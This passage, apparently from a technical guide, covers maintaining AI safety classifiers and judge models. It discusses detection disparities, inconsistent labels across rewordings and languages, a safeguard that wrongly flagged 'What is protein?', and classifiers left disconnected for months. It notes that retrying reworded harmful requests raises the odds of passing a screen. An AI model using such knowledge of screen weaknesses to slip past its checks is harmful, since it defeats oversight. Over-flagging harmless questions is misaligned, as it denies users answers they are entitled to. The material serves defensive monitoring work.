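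The card also breaks down detection rates by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It missed images of Black children at 2.5 to 4 times the rate for other groups. A lower cut-off for everyone would catch more of these images but add false alarms, and separate cut-offs would require guessing a child's race from the image. Better training data is a more promising remedy. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other classifier developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

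People still have to check the flags. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

### Rewording and translation

A live screen receives the same request in many wordings and languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether judges gave consistent labels to different versions of the same chatbot response. They translated the responses from English into five languages and had GPT-4o-Mini write ten variations of each English response to the advice queries. The table shows how often each judge gave two versions of a response the same safety rating, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

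| Judge | Six languages | Ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.3% (0.46) | 77.9% (0.34) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.65) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% (0.51) | 97.5% (0.49) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% (0.29) | 98.2% (0.63) |
| Command-A | 98.7% (0.09) | 98.4% (0.08) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% (undefined) | 98.9% (0.13) |

GPT-4o-Mini was the most consistent because it gave almost every response the same rating. Gemini's figures for the rewordings imply that when it gave one version its less common rating, it gave another version the same rating only about half the time. In one case, Gemini called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings but called the English original safe, even though it lacked them too. For responses about violence and other overt harm, four of the six judges had an alpha between 0.75 and 0.80 across languages, so the instability was worst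 where the policy left more to interpretation.

Some of the changed ratings may have been correct. The rewordings deliberately made the advice more confident or more cautious, and a cautious answer about someone's credit can be safer than a confident one. The judges also ran at their default temperature, so some ratings might have changed even if the text had not. Rating each version twice would show how much of the inconsistency is random. The study tested responses, so a team screening requests would need to repeat the test on requests.

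Even a small inconsistency in the screen helps a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 10% chance of passing, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance that at least one got through. A team can look for repeated attempts by counting near-identical requests from the same account, including those the screen passed.

### Unannounced changes

A judge model's labels for the same requests can change over time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's safeguards but received a normal answer a few days later. The change was an improvement, but a team using Fable 5 as a judge would have had its judge's behavior change within a week.

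A screen can also stop running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Testing the classifiers directly would not have revealed this, because they could have worked correctly while disconnected from that traffic. To catch such a gap, a team has to send known sensitive requests through every route that users or contractors take and check that the screen flags them.

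### A maintenance routine

The intervals and triggers below are starting points for a service like the one in the staged example.

| Check | When | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|
| Known sensitive requests sent through every route | Daily | Any of them passes |
| Number of flags and missing labels | Daily | A change of more than 20% from the same weekday |
| Fixed test set | Weekly, and before any new version | More label changes in one direction than chance explains |
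| Fresh random samples with human labels | Monthly | Precision or detection outside the planned range |
| Agreement by category and language | Monthly | A fall larger than the confidence interval |

The fixed test set should contain the policy's main categories, the service's main languages and several wordings of each difficult request. A public benchmark is a poor substitute. For example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, focuses only on refusal as the desired response, so it would be little help in testing a screen meant to let a model answer some sensitive questions with care.

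A team can compare two versions of a judge request by request by running both on the same fixed set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* compares image models this way with McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed. Suppose a new version of a judge passes 30 requests that the old one flagged and flags 12 that the old one passed. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time, so the new judge is probably more lenient. The team still needs reference labels to tell whether it is better.

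OpenAI ran the test separately for each policy area and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. A team that checks 20 categories at the usual 5% level can expect about one false alert each time, so it should repeat the test on new requests before changing a threshold. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that its results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

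A fixed set goes out of date as users find new topics and attackers find new wordings, so the routine includes fresh samples. Human labels on 400 randomly chosen flagged requests would estimate a precision of 65% to within about 5 percentage points. The sample of passed requests has to be much larger, and a panel can do the first reading as described above. People should also read some of the requests the panel passes, since the panel may make the same mistakes as the screen.

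Comparing the two sets of results helps a team find the cause of a problem. If labels on the fixed set have changed, the judge, its instruction or its host has changed. If those labels are the same but precision has fallen, the traffic has probably changed. In the staged example, halving the prevalence would lower precision from 65% to 48% even if every judge kept the same error rates.

A few customers can cause such a shift. Anthropic expected one of Fable 5's safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). If one of those organisations left, the flag rate could fall sharply even if other users' behaviour stayed the same. Calculating prevalence and precision with and without the largest sources of flags is therefore worthwhile before resetting a threshold for everyone.

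When a reset is necessary, the team needs new human labels to estimate how likely a request is to be sensitive at each score or vote count. It can then run both the old and new settings on live traffic for a week, with only the old one affecting users, and have people label a sample of the requests where the two settings disagree. The team will then see whether the new setting causes more false alarms in one language or more misses in one category before it affects users.
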